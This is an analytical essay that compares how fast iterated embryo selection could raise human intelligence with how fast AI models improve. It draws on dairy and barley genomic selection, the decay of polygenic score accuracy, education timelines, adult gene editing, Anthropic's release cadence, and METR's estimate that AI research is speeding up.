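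Human scores may be less affected by this. *Effect of Genetic Architecture and Partitioning of Training Population* (2026) explains that livestock predictions work best when the training animals are close relatives of the candidates and share long stretches of chromosome with them. Those stretches break up within a few generations. Human studies mostly use unrelated people, who share only short stretches, so a useful marker has to lie very close to its causal variant. If recombination separates the two in 0.1 per cent of meioses, 99 per cent of the links remain after ten rounds.

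Selection also makes some variants more common, and a variant that every embryo carries doesn't help in choosing between embryos. A score with an accuracy of 0.53 captures 28 per cent of the genetic variance. If selection used up half of that 28 per cent and left the remaining 72 per cent of the variance unchanged, the score's accuracy would fall to 0.40.

How quickly this happens depends on the number of variants. Suppose a score counts 100 equally important variants, each with a frequency of 50 per cent. To raise the average score by 10 SD, selection would have to raise their frequency to 85 per cent. With 10,000 variants, 53.5 per cent would be enough. Intelligence is much closer to the second case. However, a line with only ten donors would also lose many variants by chance.

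The embryos would also soon have higher scores than the people in the training data. Scores are calculated as if each variant adds the same amount whatever else is in the genome. *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult ‘polygenic g scores’* (2025) supports this for ordinary people. Outcomes rose in a straight line with score, and people 3 SD above the average score were about one to two SD ahead in adult cognitive and educational outcomes. Choosing the best of ten embryos raises the score by about 1.1 SD per round, so the embryos' scores would pass 3 SD after three rounds and would probably be higher than those of anyone now alive after seven. Nobody knows whether outcomes would keep rising in a straight line at such high scores.

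### Choosing bulls before their daughters give milk

Genomic selection spared dairy breeders most of the wait for a bull's daughters to give milk. They already had frozen semen from older bulls and milk records from those bulls' daughters, which they used to estimate each genetic marker's effect on milk production. They could then score a calf at birth.

The United States published its first official genomic evaluations in January 2009. Within a few years, most matings used bulls with no records from daughters, according to *Genomic selection in United States dairy cattle* (2022). In *Changes in Genetic Trends and Herd Statistics for Dairy Cattle*, Guinan (2021) measured how the generation interval changed in Holsteins, the main American dairy breed.

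| Parent and offspring | Interval before, in years | Interval after, in years |
|---|---|---|
| Fathers of bulls | 7.1 | 2.2 |
| Mothers of bulls | 4.0 | 2.1 |
| Fathers of cows | 6.9 | 4.0 |
| Mothers of cows | 3.8 | 3.1 |

The average of the four fell from about 5.5 years to 2.9. By the breeder's equation, that alone should nearly double yearly progress. Cole, in *How genomics transformed intensive dairy genetic improvement* (2025), reports that the yearly gain in protein yield among Holstein bulls did almost double, while the gain in fat yield rose by about 50 per cent. Guinan cites a 2016 analysis in which gains were up to four times as fast for traits such as fertility and length of productive life, which depend only weakly on genes and are hard to improve by older methods.

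French cattle breeders made less progress per generation when they shortened the interval between generations. Doublet, Croiseau and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of genomic selection on genetic diversity and genetic gain*, found that the interval for Holstein bulls halved but yearly gain rose by only 33 per cent, so progress per generation must have fallen by a third. In the other two breeds they studied, it fell by about a tenth. The shorter intervals more than made up for the smaller gain per generation.

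This is good evidence that breeders can select animals before seeing how their offspring perform, but much weaker evidence that selection would work for ten generations without new measurements. A young Holstein bull has sons when he is about 2.2 years old and grandsons when he is about 4.4. His first daughters are born at about the same time as his sons and start to give milk two years later. Breeders therefore get the daughters' first milk records at about the time his grandsons are born, and can correct their predictions before breeding many more generations.

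Cattle breeders constantly collect new measurements. When genomic selection was new, many people asked whether farms could spend less on measuring cows. Cole says it is now clear that "ongoing data collection is essential" for further improvement. The American database holds more than 10 million genotypes, over 90 per cent of them from females.

*Revolutionize livestock breeding in the future* (Hou, An and colleagues, 2018) proposes breeding livestock in a dish, with a cycle of about two months from embryo to embryo. Breeders would still raise some embryos into animals and use their performance to update the predictions. But a cow takes nearly three years from implantation to first milk, so breeders would complete about 16 cycles before they could measure milk from the first. Hou and colleagues concede that accuracy might fall over several generations.

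### What happens without new measurements

Neyhart, Tiede and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating Methods of Updating Training Data in Long-Term Genomewide Selection*, simulated 15 cycles of barley breeding, starting from the DNA of 764 real barley lines. In each cycle the program scored 1,000 new lines and bred from the best 100. Most versions simulated growing 150 of the new lines and added their measurements to the training data, while one version used the original data throughout.

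Without updates, the score remained accurate at first, but by the fifth cycle it was less accurate than in any other version, and after about the eighth the barley hardly improved. This population still ended with more genetic variation than the others. Improvement had stalled because the score could no longer detect the useful differences.

Almost any new data helped, and in the long run adding random lines worked about as well as choosing lines by elaborate statistical criteria. But the simulated trait had only 100 causal variants, and about 70 per cent of them had stopped varying by the last cycle. A trait with thousands of variants should lose its variation more slowly.

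Accuracy declines more slowly in studies of real animals. *Efficiency of Recurrent Genomic Selection in Panmictic Populations* (2025) cites work on commercial pigs in which accuracy fell by 19 per cent for growth and 41 per cent for fitness traits between the first and ninth generations after training. *Response and inbreeding from a genomic selection experiment in layer chickens* reports that accuracy fell substantially without retraining, but less than expected from the birds' increasingly distant relationship to the training flock.

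Some genetic predictions last unusually long. In *Mixture models detect large effect QTL better than GBLUP*, the best models were trained on only 295 animals and still explained 10 per cent of the variation in a trait seven generations later. But that trait depended partly on a single variant with a large effect, and researchers have found no common variant like that for intelligence.

The next table applies several rates of decline to the laboratory described earlier, which has ten donors, ten embryos per family and a starting accuracy of 0.53. The last row roughly imitates the barley result.

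| Decline in accuracy | Accuracy in round 10 | IQ points gained in ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 55 |
| As for growth in pigs | 0.42 | 49 |
| 5 per cent per round | 0.33 | 44 |
| As for fitness traits in pigs | 0.29 | 42 |
| Steady fall to zero by round 8 | 0 | 23 |

If human scores lost accuracy as they do in pigs, the laboratory would keep at least three-quarters of the expected gain. Ten rounds on prediction alone could therefore be worthwhile, but fifty would not, because at a loss of 5 per cent per round, accuracy would be down to about 0.04 by the fiftieth. *Long-term response to genomic selection* reaches a similar conclusion from another simulation. It calls ten generations without retraining impractical, but considers it reasonable for breeders to reuse the same data for several generations if a trait is difficult or expensive to measure, as adult intelligence surely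 is.

The laboratory would not see the decline as it happened. It would be selecting for high scores, so the embryos' scores would keep rising whether or not the children would turn out more able. Plant breeders face the same problem on a smaller scale. *Enhanced disease resistance in chickpea and canola via MAGPIE* (2026) predicts an improvement in chickpeas by the seventh cycle of selection, but it reports checks on grown plants from only the first and third cycles, so it treats the later figure as an expectation.

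A laboratory could improve its score by using larger studies of ordinary adults, without waiting for selected children to grow up. These studies might also identify the causal variants, so that the score would rely less on nearby markers that recombination can separate from them. *Incorporating information of causal variants in genomic prediction* (2025) tested the use of causal variants in simulated livestock. When the researchers included variants that explained 80 per cent of the genetic variance, one of their methods lost accuracy more slowly. Variants that explained only 5 per cent did not change the rate of decline.

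### How accurate today's scores are

The starting accuracy may matter more than the decline. *Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs* (2025) tested a score for intelligence on about a thousand pairs of non-identical twins from England and Wales. Such twins differ genetically about as much as two embryos from the same couple. Across the population, adults whose score was 1 SD higher did 0.30 SD better on intelligence tests, but between twins the difference was only 0.15 SD. The other 0.15 SD comes from things whole families share, many of them connected with parents' education and income. Choosing among a couple's embryos does not change those.

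Under the earlier assumptions, 0.15 corresponds to an accuracy of 0.21. Choosing the best of ten embryos would then add 2.4 IQ points, and ten rounds of IES would add 22 points even if the score never went out of date.

One company has reported much better results for its own score. It compared 4,642 pairs of siblings in the UK Biobank, a large British health study. For each SD by which their scores differed, siblings differed by 0.36 SD on a short reasoning test. The company estimates that a perfectly reliable test would have given 0.46, which implies an accuracy of 0.65 and a gain of 67 points from ten rounds. It has not published its full method for building the score, so other researchers cannot reproduce it.

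The company's score also worked less well in people whose ancestry differed from that of the training sample. Its effect was 66 per cent as large in African American children as in European American children, and 59 per cent as large in East Asian American children, though that last group was small. This shows that human scores can lose much of their accuracy when the genomes change, although a difference in ancestry isn't the same as ten rounds of selection.

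### Testing at eleven instead of twenty-five

Sparrow argues that theory and population studies can guide a breeding programme only up to a point, and that ultimately the only way to find out whether a genome produces greater abilities is to create a child and "study them over their lifetime".

For intelligence, tests in childhood would give much of the answer. In June 1932 nearly every eleven-year-old at school in Scotland sat the same intelligence test. The psychologist Ian Deary and colleagues gave 101 of them the test again at age 77, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.63. The correlation between scores at 11 and 25 is probably higher, since the gap is much shorter.

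The twin study suggests that the effects of a polygenic score also appear early. A 1 SD difference in score between twins was associated with a difference in intelligence of 0.12 SD at ages 7 to 10 and 0.15 SD in adulthood. These estimates are too uncertain to show that the effect grows with age, but a childhood test would apparently detect most of it.

The laboratory would also not need many children to check its predictions. The average IQ of ten children is uncertain by only about 5 points, so if the laboratory expected a gain of 42 points and the children averaged 20 points above normal at age 11, it would know that its predictions were badly wrong. Checking a gain of 6 points from ordinary embryo selection would take a hundred or more children and a similar number of unselected ones for comparison.

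The next table shows how many further rounds a laboratory could complete at seven months each while it waited for results.

| Result | Years from implantation | Further rounds completed |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence test at 7 | 7.75 | 13 |
| Intelligence test at 11 | 11.75 | 20 |
| End of research training at 25 | 25.75 | 44 |
| Typical diagnosis of type 2 diabetes at 45 | 45.75 | 78 |

A cautious laboratory could stop after ten rounds, wait until the first children were 11, correct its score and continue. It would then average one generation every 21 months, which is still 17 times as fast as ordinary human reproduction.

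Early tests could mislead if enhanced children developed at an unusual pace. A child who needed a longer childhood to reach a higher level might have disappointing results at 11. A test score also would not show whether someone would become a good researcher. But for deciding whether the polygenic score still works, the years from 11 to 25 would add much less information than the first 11 years.

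### Harm that appears later

A child who does very well on an intelligence test at 11 may still develop a serious illness at 40, so testing intelligence early does not shorten the wait to learn about later health problems. Schizophrenia usually appears between the late teens and the mid-thirties, and Alzheimer's disease mostly after 65. Fertility problems may go unnoticed until someone tries to have a child.

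Dairy cattle show how selection can do harm that breeders are slow to correct. *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle* reports that between 1964 and 2004 the average American Holstein's yearly milk yield rose by 79 per cent, but cows came to take about 30 days longer to conceive. The University of Minnesota had kept a herd of unselected Holsteins under the same conditions as a selected one. The unselected cows' fertility did not change, so changes in feeding or management cannot explain the decline in the selected cows.

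The United States began publishing genetic evaluations of cow fertility only in 2003. Guinan found that the genetic decline among Holstein bulls ended around 2008 and fertility has improved slightly since. Breeders could fix the problem because they had decades of records and could change what they selected for. A human laboratory could also select against known disease risks, but it would have no score for a harm that nobody had thought to measure.

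Ordinary adults can provide some warning, since a few already have high scores. In the company's comparisons within families, people with higher scores for cognitive ability were less likely to have high blood pressure. The study found no clear effect on Alzheimer's disease, but it included only 461 cases and most participants were too young to have developed it. Such studies also provide little evidence about embryos with scores far above those of anyone alive, or about faulty epigenetic marks, which a score doesn't cover.

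Sparrow does not think risks that appear late in life would rule out IES. Nobody can be sure that IVF is safe until a generation of people conceived through it has lived out their lives, and the oldest is only 48. Doctors offered it anyway, and ordinary conception carries risks too. Sparrow also mentions a more controversial argument, that children with lives worth living could not say the technique had harmed them, because without it they would never have existed. He expects animal and laboratory tests could be enough to justify the first births.

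Those first births would not justify thousands more straight away. If a laboratory finished ten rounds in 2038, as in the optimistic schedule above, the children would sit their intelligence tests in about 2050 and reach the typical age for a diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in about 2084.

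## How long growing up and education take, and what could be cut

The timelines so far allow 25 years for an enhanced child to grow up and train as a researcher. During those years the child's brain develops, and they go to school and learn a specialism. Most researchers then work for several more years before they find anything important. The table shows roughly when each stage ends today.

| Stage | Typical age at the end |
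|---|---|
| Brain development | 18 to 20 for concentration and planning, the thirties for some of the wiring |
| School and first degree | 18 and about 22 |
| Specialist training | about 30 for a US biologist with a doctorate |
| Nobel-level discovery | most often the thirties or forties |

### When the brain is ready

Research takes planning, concentration and the ability to hold several ideas in mind at once, which psychologists call executive functions. *A canonical trajectory of executive function maturation from adolescence to adulthood* combined results from 10,766 people aged 8 to 35 on 17 tasks. Performance improved quickly between 10 and 15 and reached adult levels at 18 to 20.

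Brain scans show that some development goes on for much longer. According to *Topological turning points across the human lifespan*, the trend in how brain regions connect changes at about ages 9, 32, 66 and 83. *Waves of Maturation and Senescence in Micro-structural MRI Markers* reports that the estimated amount of myelin, a fatty insulation that speeds up nerve signals, levelled off in the brain's outer layer only at about age 37.

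But people can do original work before these changes are complete. The economist Benjamin Jones notes in *Age and Great Invention* (2008) that Einstein and the physicist Paul Dirac both made major contributions at 26. Performance on tasks is therefore a better guide than scans to when the brain is ready for research, and it suggests an age of about 18 to 20. Most of the delay after that is due to education.

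### Doctorates at 30, discoveries at 40

The median US doctorate recipient in 2024 was 31.4 years old, according to NCSES, the government's science statistics agency. Biologists tend to finish a little younger. NCSES's *Median years to science and engineering research doctorate* gives 7.8 years as the typical gap between a biologist's first degree and doctorate, so someone who graduated at 22 would finish at about 30. Some people spend part of that time working rather than training. Even so, 25 is an optimistic age to start useful research in reproductive biology.

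Important discoveries usually come later in life still. Jones collected the ages at which 544 Nobel Prize winners did their key research and 286 inventors made notable technological advances in the twentieth century. About 14 per cent were under 30, though none was under 19; 42 per cent were in their thirties, 30 per cent in their forties, and the rest were older.

The average age at which achievers made their discoveries rose by about six years over the twentieth century, partly because the population as a whole grew older. To account for this, Jones compared the ages of American achievers with the ages of the whole population. The age at which they typically began active research rose from 23 in 1900 to 31 in 2000, and their most productive age rose from about 30 to nearly 40. Their productivity after middle age barely changed, so they did not make up for the later start. Jones estimates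 that the later start reduced what an innovator could achieve in a lifetime by 30 per cent.

### The burden of knowledge

Jones's explanation is that each generation has more to learn before it can add anything new, an idea known as the burden of knowledge. A simple version of the model is

E = b × D

where *E* is the time spent in training, *b* is the breadth of the field a person masters, and *D* is the distance to the frontier, or how much there is to learn in a field of a given breadth. If *D* doubles, students have to train for twice as long or learn a field half as broad.

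Inventors seem to have both trained for longer and become more specialised. Among people who took out US patents between 1975 and 2000, the age at first patent rose at a rate of six years per century. Teams grew by more than 10 per cent a decade, and inventors became less likely to switch to a different area of technology. It is hard to explain longer training together with more specialisation unless *D* had grown.

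The two world wars provide a natural experiment on whether the training is necessary. Jones looked at future Nobel winners who were between their first degree and doctorate when a war broke out. They finished their doctorates about two years later than other winners, so they apparently had to make up the training they had missed. Those interrupted by the Second World War also made their great discoveries two to three years later, but the First World War had little such effect.

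Jones considers other reasons why training might have grown longer. One is that people live longer, which gives them more time to benefit from education. But few great discoveries come after 60, and longer lives can't explain why the trend differed between fields. Another is that young scientists may need more time to build a reputation before they can get a grant. That may be part of the reason, but economists also began making their discoveries later in life, and they seldom need large grants.

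If the trend continued, the starting age would rise by another two years during the 25 years an enhanced child took to grow up. But a new field can be an exception. Physicists made their great discoveries at younger ages in the early twentieth century, when quantum mechanics replaced much of the old theory and left less to learn. Growing human eggs from stem cells is also a young field, and students may be able to reach its frontier unusually fast, but it will be several decades older by the time enhanced children are ready to join it.

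### Skipping a grade

Some of the time people spend in education is unnecessary. Schools group children by age, so the ablest pupils often wait for the others to catch up. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which began in the early 1970s, has followed thousands of such pupils into middle age. It found them by giving 12- and 13-year-olds the SAT, a test that Americans usually take at about 17 to apply to college.

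Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2012), in *When Less Is More*, used this study to find out what happened to pupils who skipped a grade. They drew on 3,467 participants in the top 1 per cent for mathematical ability, comparing 363 grade-skippers with 657 others who had similar test scores, interests and family backgrounds. In the table, STEM means science, technology, engineering and mathematics.

| Outcome | Grade-skippers | Matched pupils | Difference |
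|---|---|---|---|
| Earned any doctorate | 32.0% | 20.1% | 1.6 times as many |
| Earned a STEM PhD | 16.3% | 7.9% | 2.1 times as many |
| Published STEM research | 20.9% | 13.4% | 1.6 times as many |
| Held a patent | 8.5% | 5.2% | 1.6 times as many |
| Median age at STEM PhD | 26.2 | 27.8 | 1.6 years earlier |
| Median age at first STEM publication | 25.6 | 27.1 | 1.5 years earlier |
| Median age at first patent | 34.6 | 35.4 | 0.8 years earlier |

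Most of the students who skipped grades skipped only one, so the most anyone could expect to save is about a year and a half. The benefits in science went mainly to men. Women who skipped a grade were slightly less likely to earn a STEM PhD than similar women who hadn't, and more of them went into law.

The comparison has a serious weakness. Families or teachers, rather than chance, decided who skipped a grade, and those pupils may have been more ambitious than their matches in ways the questionnaires missed. Park and colleagues calculated that such a hidden difference could account for the higher rates of success if it raised the odds of skipping by between 11 and 34 per cent, depending on the outcome. They accept that hidden differences may explain the entire effect. The time saved is easier to believe than the doubling of PhDs, since a pupil who leaves school a year early can start university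 a year early.

Ability seems to affect whether someone earns a doctorate far more than skipping a grade does. Lubinski and Benbow (2021) report that 20 per cent of the matched pupils who didn't skip a grade earned a doctorate, compared with fewer than 2 per cent of Americans.

The pupils the study recruited between 1980 and 1983 are the most useful group for predicting what enhanced children might do. They had scores in mathematics or verbal reasoning that about one person in 10,000 reaches at that age. In the earlier example, ten rounds of iterated selection would put the average child at a level that one person in 8,000 reaches today, so the two groups would be similar in ability. Among the 1980s pupils who earned STEM PhDs, the skippers did so at a median age of 26.3 and their matches at 27.0. Both the skippers and their matches published their first research at about 26.

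In this group, pupils who skipped a grade first published only about four months earlier than those who didn't, compared with nearly three years earlier among pupils recruited in the early 1970s. Park and colleagues suggest that by the 1980s the pupils who stayed in their grade had other ways to move ahead, such as taking college courses during high school. But in all three groups, those who skipped a grade first published at about 25 or 26. Faster schooling can apparently bring very able people to research by their mid-twenties, but doing so much sooner would probably require changes to university education too.

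Many enhanced children might not become researchers. Even among the study's one-in-10,000 pupils who skipped a grade, only 29 per cent earned a STEM PhD.

### What AI tutors have achieved

Good private tutors help pupils learn faster, but they are expensive. AI could give every child a tutor, and several randomised trials have tested AI tutors in the last two years. The results are encouraging over short periods but weaker over long ones.

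In *StudentBench* (2026), students spent one hour preparing for the GRE, an entrance test for graduate school, with either an AI or a human tutor. The two groups' gains were equivalent, defined in advance as differing by less than 0.25 SD. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students who could use AI in a single learning session scored 0.28 SD higher on a test than students who could not. Their advantage later fell from 7.2 percentage points to 3.9, though a drop of that size could be due to chance.

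*Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues, 2026) followed English pupils through four weeks of science revision. Half were assigned an AI tutor for about 30 minutes a week, and the rest revised for the same time however they liked. The AI group scored 0.33 standard deviations higher on a test of the topic they had revised. But almost a third of the pupils did not take the final test, and more were missing from the comparison group, so the two groups may no longer have been alike.

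*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team, Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial with 165 British pupils in which human tutors checked every message that an AI drafted. Pupils who had this help answered the first question on the next topic correctly 66 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for those helped by a human alone, though the true difference could be zero. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in a five-month programming course in Taipei, where all 770 students had an AI tutor. For half of them, software also chose each practice problem to suit their progress, which raised their scores by 0.15 SD on a final exam taken without AI.

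The longest trial, reported in *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026), ran for two school years in 18 Tennessee middle schools and studied pupils who needed extra help with mathematics. Some practised on Khan Academy, a learning website, with its AI tutor Khanmigo, while others had their usual extra lessons. The Khanmigo group gained 0.06 to 0.08 SD more per school year, about what earlier research would predict for Khan Academy without AI. Most pupils rarely used the tutor, and the typical pupil sent it no messages on two-thirds of the days they practised.

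None of these trials measured whether pupils could finish school sooner, but their results can be roughly converted into time saved. Chung and colleagues cite estimates that a gain of 0.15 SD equals six to nine months of schooling, which makes a full year worth 0.2 to 0.3 SD. An extra 0.07 SD a year would speed up learning by a quarter to a third. If that held in every subject for 13 years, pupils could leave school about two and a half to three and a half years early. That is a big assumption, because the Tennessee pupils were behind in mathematics, the AI may not have contributed to the gains, and early gains often fade.

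Enhanced children might use a tutor much better than the pupils in Tennessee did. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports the most promising results when AI help was part of an exercise that pupils had to master before moving on, although even those gains were only marginally significant on a later test. But no tutor can make human eggs grow faster. A doctoral student who can run two experiments a year and needs six attempts will spend three years on them.

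### Whether enhanced children would grow up at the same pace

All of this evidence comes from children who were not enhanced. Two findings about the brain suggest that greater intelligence could itself make childhood longer.

The brain's need for energy may limit how fast children can grow. In 2014 the anthropologist Christopher Kuzawa and colleagues estimated that the brain's demand for glucose peaks at around the age of five, when it takes about 43 per cent of all the energy a child needs. Children's bodies grow most slowly when their brains use the most energy, which may be why human childhood is so long. If an enhanced brain needed even more energy, the body might have to grow more slowly still. But nobody has shown that it would need more, and children with plenty of food might be able to eat more to make up the difference. Slower physical growth would also do little to stop a clever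 teenager from working in a laboratory.

In 2006 Philip Shaw and colleagues published repeated brain scans of about 300 children and teenagers. In children with average IQs, parts of the frontal cortex, the outer layer of the front of the brain, were thickest before the age of six and then thinned. In children with IQs above about 120, the same parts kept thickening until about age 11. Intelligence may therefore depend on a longer period of development. But the children with higher IQs already did better on tests than others of the same age, so their longer development had not held them back. The difference in timing was also over by early adolescence, long before people finish a doctorate.

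Enhanced children could take longer to reach their full ability and still surpass today's adults early, just as a tall boy may keep growing until 18 but pass the average man's height at 14. The one-in-10,000 pupils did something like this. Before turning 13, they scored at least 700 out of 800 in mathematics, or 630 in verbal reasoning, on a test meant for 17-year-olds. Their PhDs at 26 or 27 also don't suggest that they matured late.

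This evidence, the best available, suggests that children with gains of around 55 points would mature at a fairly normal pace. We can infer much less from it about larger gains, because too few people have ever reached those levels to be studied.

### Starting research at 18

If enhanced people could do useful research at 18 instead of 25, the 31-year timeline for ten rounds of laboratory selection would fall to 24 years. That would save seven years, while making all ten rounds instant would save only five.

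The next table compares starting ages of 18, 25 and 31. The third column assumes a 5 per cent chance each year that AGI arrives. The last two columns use the earlier feedback model, in which 7.5 extra points make research either 20 per cent faster ("weak feedback") or three times as fast ("strong feedback").

| Age at start of research | Years from first round to first researchers | Chance that they arrive before AGI | Gain in year 100, weak feedback | Gain in year 100, strong feedback |
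|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 24 | 29% | 39 points | 225 points |
| 25 | 31 | 20% | 37 points | 140 points |
| 31 | 37 | 15% | 36 points | 105 points |

Saving the seven years matters a lot to someone who wants enhanced researchers before AGI arrives, because it raises the chance of success by nearly half. For the total gain over a century, the starting age matters much only if feedback is strong. A 24-year cycle allows only four rounds of feedback in that time, compared with three for a 31-year cycle. The figures in the total gain column are again useful only for comparison.

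Some people can start at 18, but the mid-twenties seem more realistic for a whole cohort. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, earned a doctorate from Harvard at 18 in 1913, and a few participants in the study of precocious pupils published research in their teens. But Wiener had less to learn than a student today, and Jones found no great discovery by anyone under 19. If AI tutoring saved three more years than the opportunities the 1980s pupils had, the typical starting age might fall to about 23, and the total to 29 years.

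### Treating adults

Enhancing adults would avoid the wait for childhood. It would also nearly remove the testing lag, because volunteers could take an intelligence test before the treatment and another a few months later. And doctors could treat experienced researchers, who already know their subject.

The most direct method would be to edit genes in the adult brain. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's survey of ways to increase human intelligence gives an optimistic ceiling of 2 or 3 SD (30 to 45 IQ points) for this method. That is less than the 55 points in the example of ten rounds of selection, but it would be an enormous gain for someone who was already a leading scientist.

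Editing an adult brain is much harder than editing an embryo. A change to a fertilised egg passes to every cell that grows from it. An adult brain has about 86 billion neurons, which no longer divide, so the editing tools would have to reach each neuron individually. Whatever carries the tools must also cross the blood-brain barrier, which keeps most large molecules out of the brain.

The tools can also damage DNA. Suppose a treatment makes 500 edits in each cell, and each edit has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing serious harm. The share of treated cells that suffer at least one harmful change is then

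1 − 0.999^500 ≈ 39 per cent.

A laboratory that edits stem cells can test them, throw away the damaged ones and make an embryo from a healthy one, but doctors can't do this with the neurons of a living person.

Genetic research supports the earlier worry that edits to an adult might come too late. In 2016 Aysu Okbay and colleagues studied the genes of about 300,000 people and found that many genes linked to educational attainment are especially active in the brain before birth. Benson-Tilsen adds that some periods in which children learn particular skills easily will have passed. If the benefits of editing simply add up across cells and variants, the adult gain is roughly

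G × s × d

where *G* is what the same edits would achieve in an embryo, *s* is the share of the relevant cells they reach, and *d* is the share of their effect that doesn't depend on early development. With invented figures of 60 points for *G* and one half for each of the others, the gain is 15 points. Nobody knows the real value of *d*, and if it turned out to be close to zero, better delivery would not help.

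Benson-Tilsen also considers drugs that might give adults back a child's ability to learn, but connections that the brain removed in childhood may be gone for good. Today's electronic implants have fewer than 10,000 connections to the brain, and Benson-Tilsen thinks a major improvement in problem-solving would probably take more than a million. Surgeons could add new neurons instead, but a commenter who had spent several years studying enhancement warned that badly connected neurons can do more harm than having too few.

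Even after a successful treatment, an adult who became 2 SD smarter might need about ten years to master a new field, according to one reply in the discussion of the survey. On that estimate, if a treatment became available in 2046, newcomers to enhancement research would be ready in about 2056, eight years before the first researchers in the optimistic schedule for iterated selection. People already in the field could contribute almost at once, but if Benson-Tilsen's ceiling is right, their gains would stop at 2 or 3 SD even with repeated, improved treatments.

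## How fast AI systems improve from one generation to the next

A developer trains an AI model once and stores the result as a large file of numbers. Anyone who has the file and enough chips can run thousands of copies, each of which starts with everything the original learned in training. People can't pass on their knowledge this way. A hundred enhanced geneticists would each need 25 years to grow up and study, for a total of 2,500 person-years.

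Each copy uses chips and electricity while it runs, but the cost is falling fast. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, gives the example of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, which cost $20 per million tokens (words or parts of words) in late 2022. Less than three years later, a faster and better model cost about $0.04. The paper estimates that lower costs and a growing supply of chips let the "AI population", the number of models that can run at once, grow about 25-fold a year. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year.

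### Two months between releases

Developers can improve an AI system in several ways, and some take much longer than others. The quickest is to give an existing model better tools or instructions, which may take days. Further training teaches an existing model new skills, for example by rewarding it for solving programming problems. Pretraining creates a new model from scratch, mostly using huge amounts of text, and usually takes a few months. All of these methods need chips and data centres, which take longer to build.

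Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, released a new version of its Opus model about every two months between February and September 2026. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a page from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models, dates that version to 5 February, ten weeks after the previous Opus release. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.8* lists 4.7, 4.8, 5 and 5.5 as the versions that followed, and 5.5 came out in September. A more powerful line of models reached version 5.2 on 9 November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). It isn't clear from version numbers which releases needed a new pretraining run, but versions only two months apart are probably mostly the result of further training.

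These releases brought real improvements. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single capability score. Opus 4.6 scored 156, four points more than its predecessor, and ranked second among the models Epoch AI tracked. It now ranks 37th, and the best score is 173.

The next table compares these cycles with the 25 years it takes to raise and educate an enhanced researcher. The two-month figure comes from the release dates above, and the other figures for AI are rough estimates.

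| What changes | Time per cycle | Cycles in 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| Tools and instructions | 1 week | 1,300 |
| Further training | 2 months | 150 |
| New pretraining run, with preparation | 6 months to 2 years | 12 to 50 |
| New generation of AI chips | 1 to 2 years | 12 to 25 |
| New data centre | 1 to 3 years | 8 to 25 |
| New chip factory | 3 to 5 years | 5 to 8 |
| Enhanced researchers | 25 years | 1 |

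Even a chip factory takes much less time to build than a child takes to grow up. AI development cycles also overlap, since a company can train this year's model while builders work on the data centre for the next one.

### How much of the work AI already does

Gains compound only if each model helps build the next, however short the gaps between releases. AI companies already use their models this way, often before the public can. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that models took four years to go from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Fortune (2026) reported that by June 2026 Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its software, and that the company's engineers produced about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025.

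An eightfold increase in code can produce a smaller increase in research. AI often writes longer code than a person would, and some of that code does jobs that nobody would have bothered with before. Researchers also have to choose questions and interpret results. If code and all other inputs matter equally, and only the amount of code rises, research output grows by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8.

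People still direct most of the work. Anthropic says Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August the company's AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Human attention had become the bottleneck. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

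No AI can yet build its successor without human help. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark puts the chance that an AI will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60 per cent, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

### Twice as fast as before

The best outside evidence on whether this help speeds up progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

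Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current speed-up.

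Outsiders can't check the most important evidence for a speed-up in AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of the remaining evidence concerns tasks with clear right answers, and progress on other tasks may be slower. Some speed-up is still likely, since nearly all the estimates show one. Some experts had expected less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

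Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that models improve because developers use more computing power and researchers find better methods. AI research assistants speed up only the search for better methods, so if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more.

The growth rates in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* show how this works. Computing power for the largest training runs grows about 4.5-fold a year. Better training methods add a factor of 3, and improvements made after pretraining add another 3, so better methods contribute 9-fold a year. Together that makes

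4.5 × 9 ≈ 40-fold a year.

Doubling the pace would fit two years of progress into one, which means growing about 1,640-fold in a year. If computing power still grows 4.5-fold, the remaining factor of 364 has to come from better methods. At the old rate, that improvement would take 2.7 years, so research on methods has to go 2.7 times as fast.

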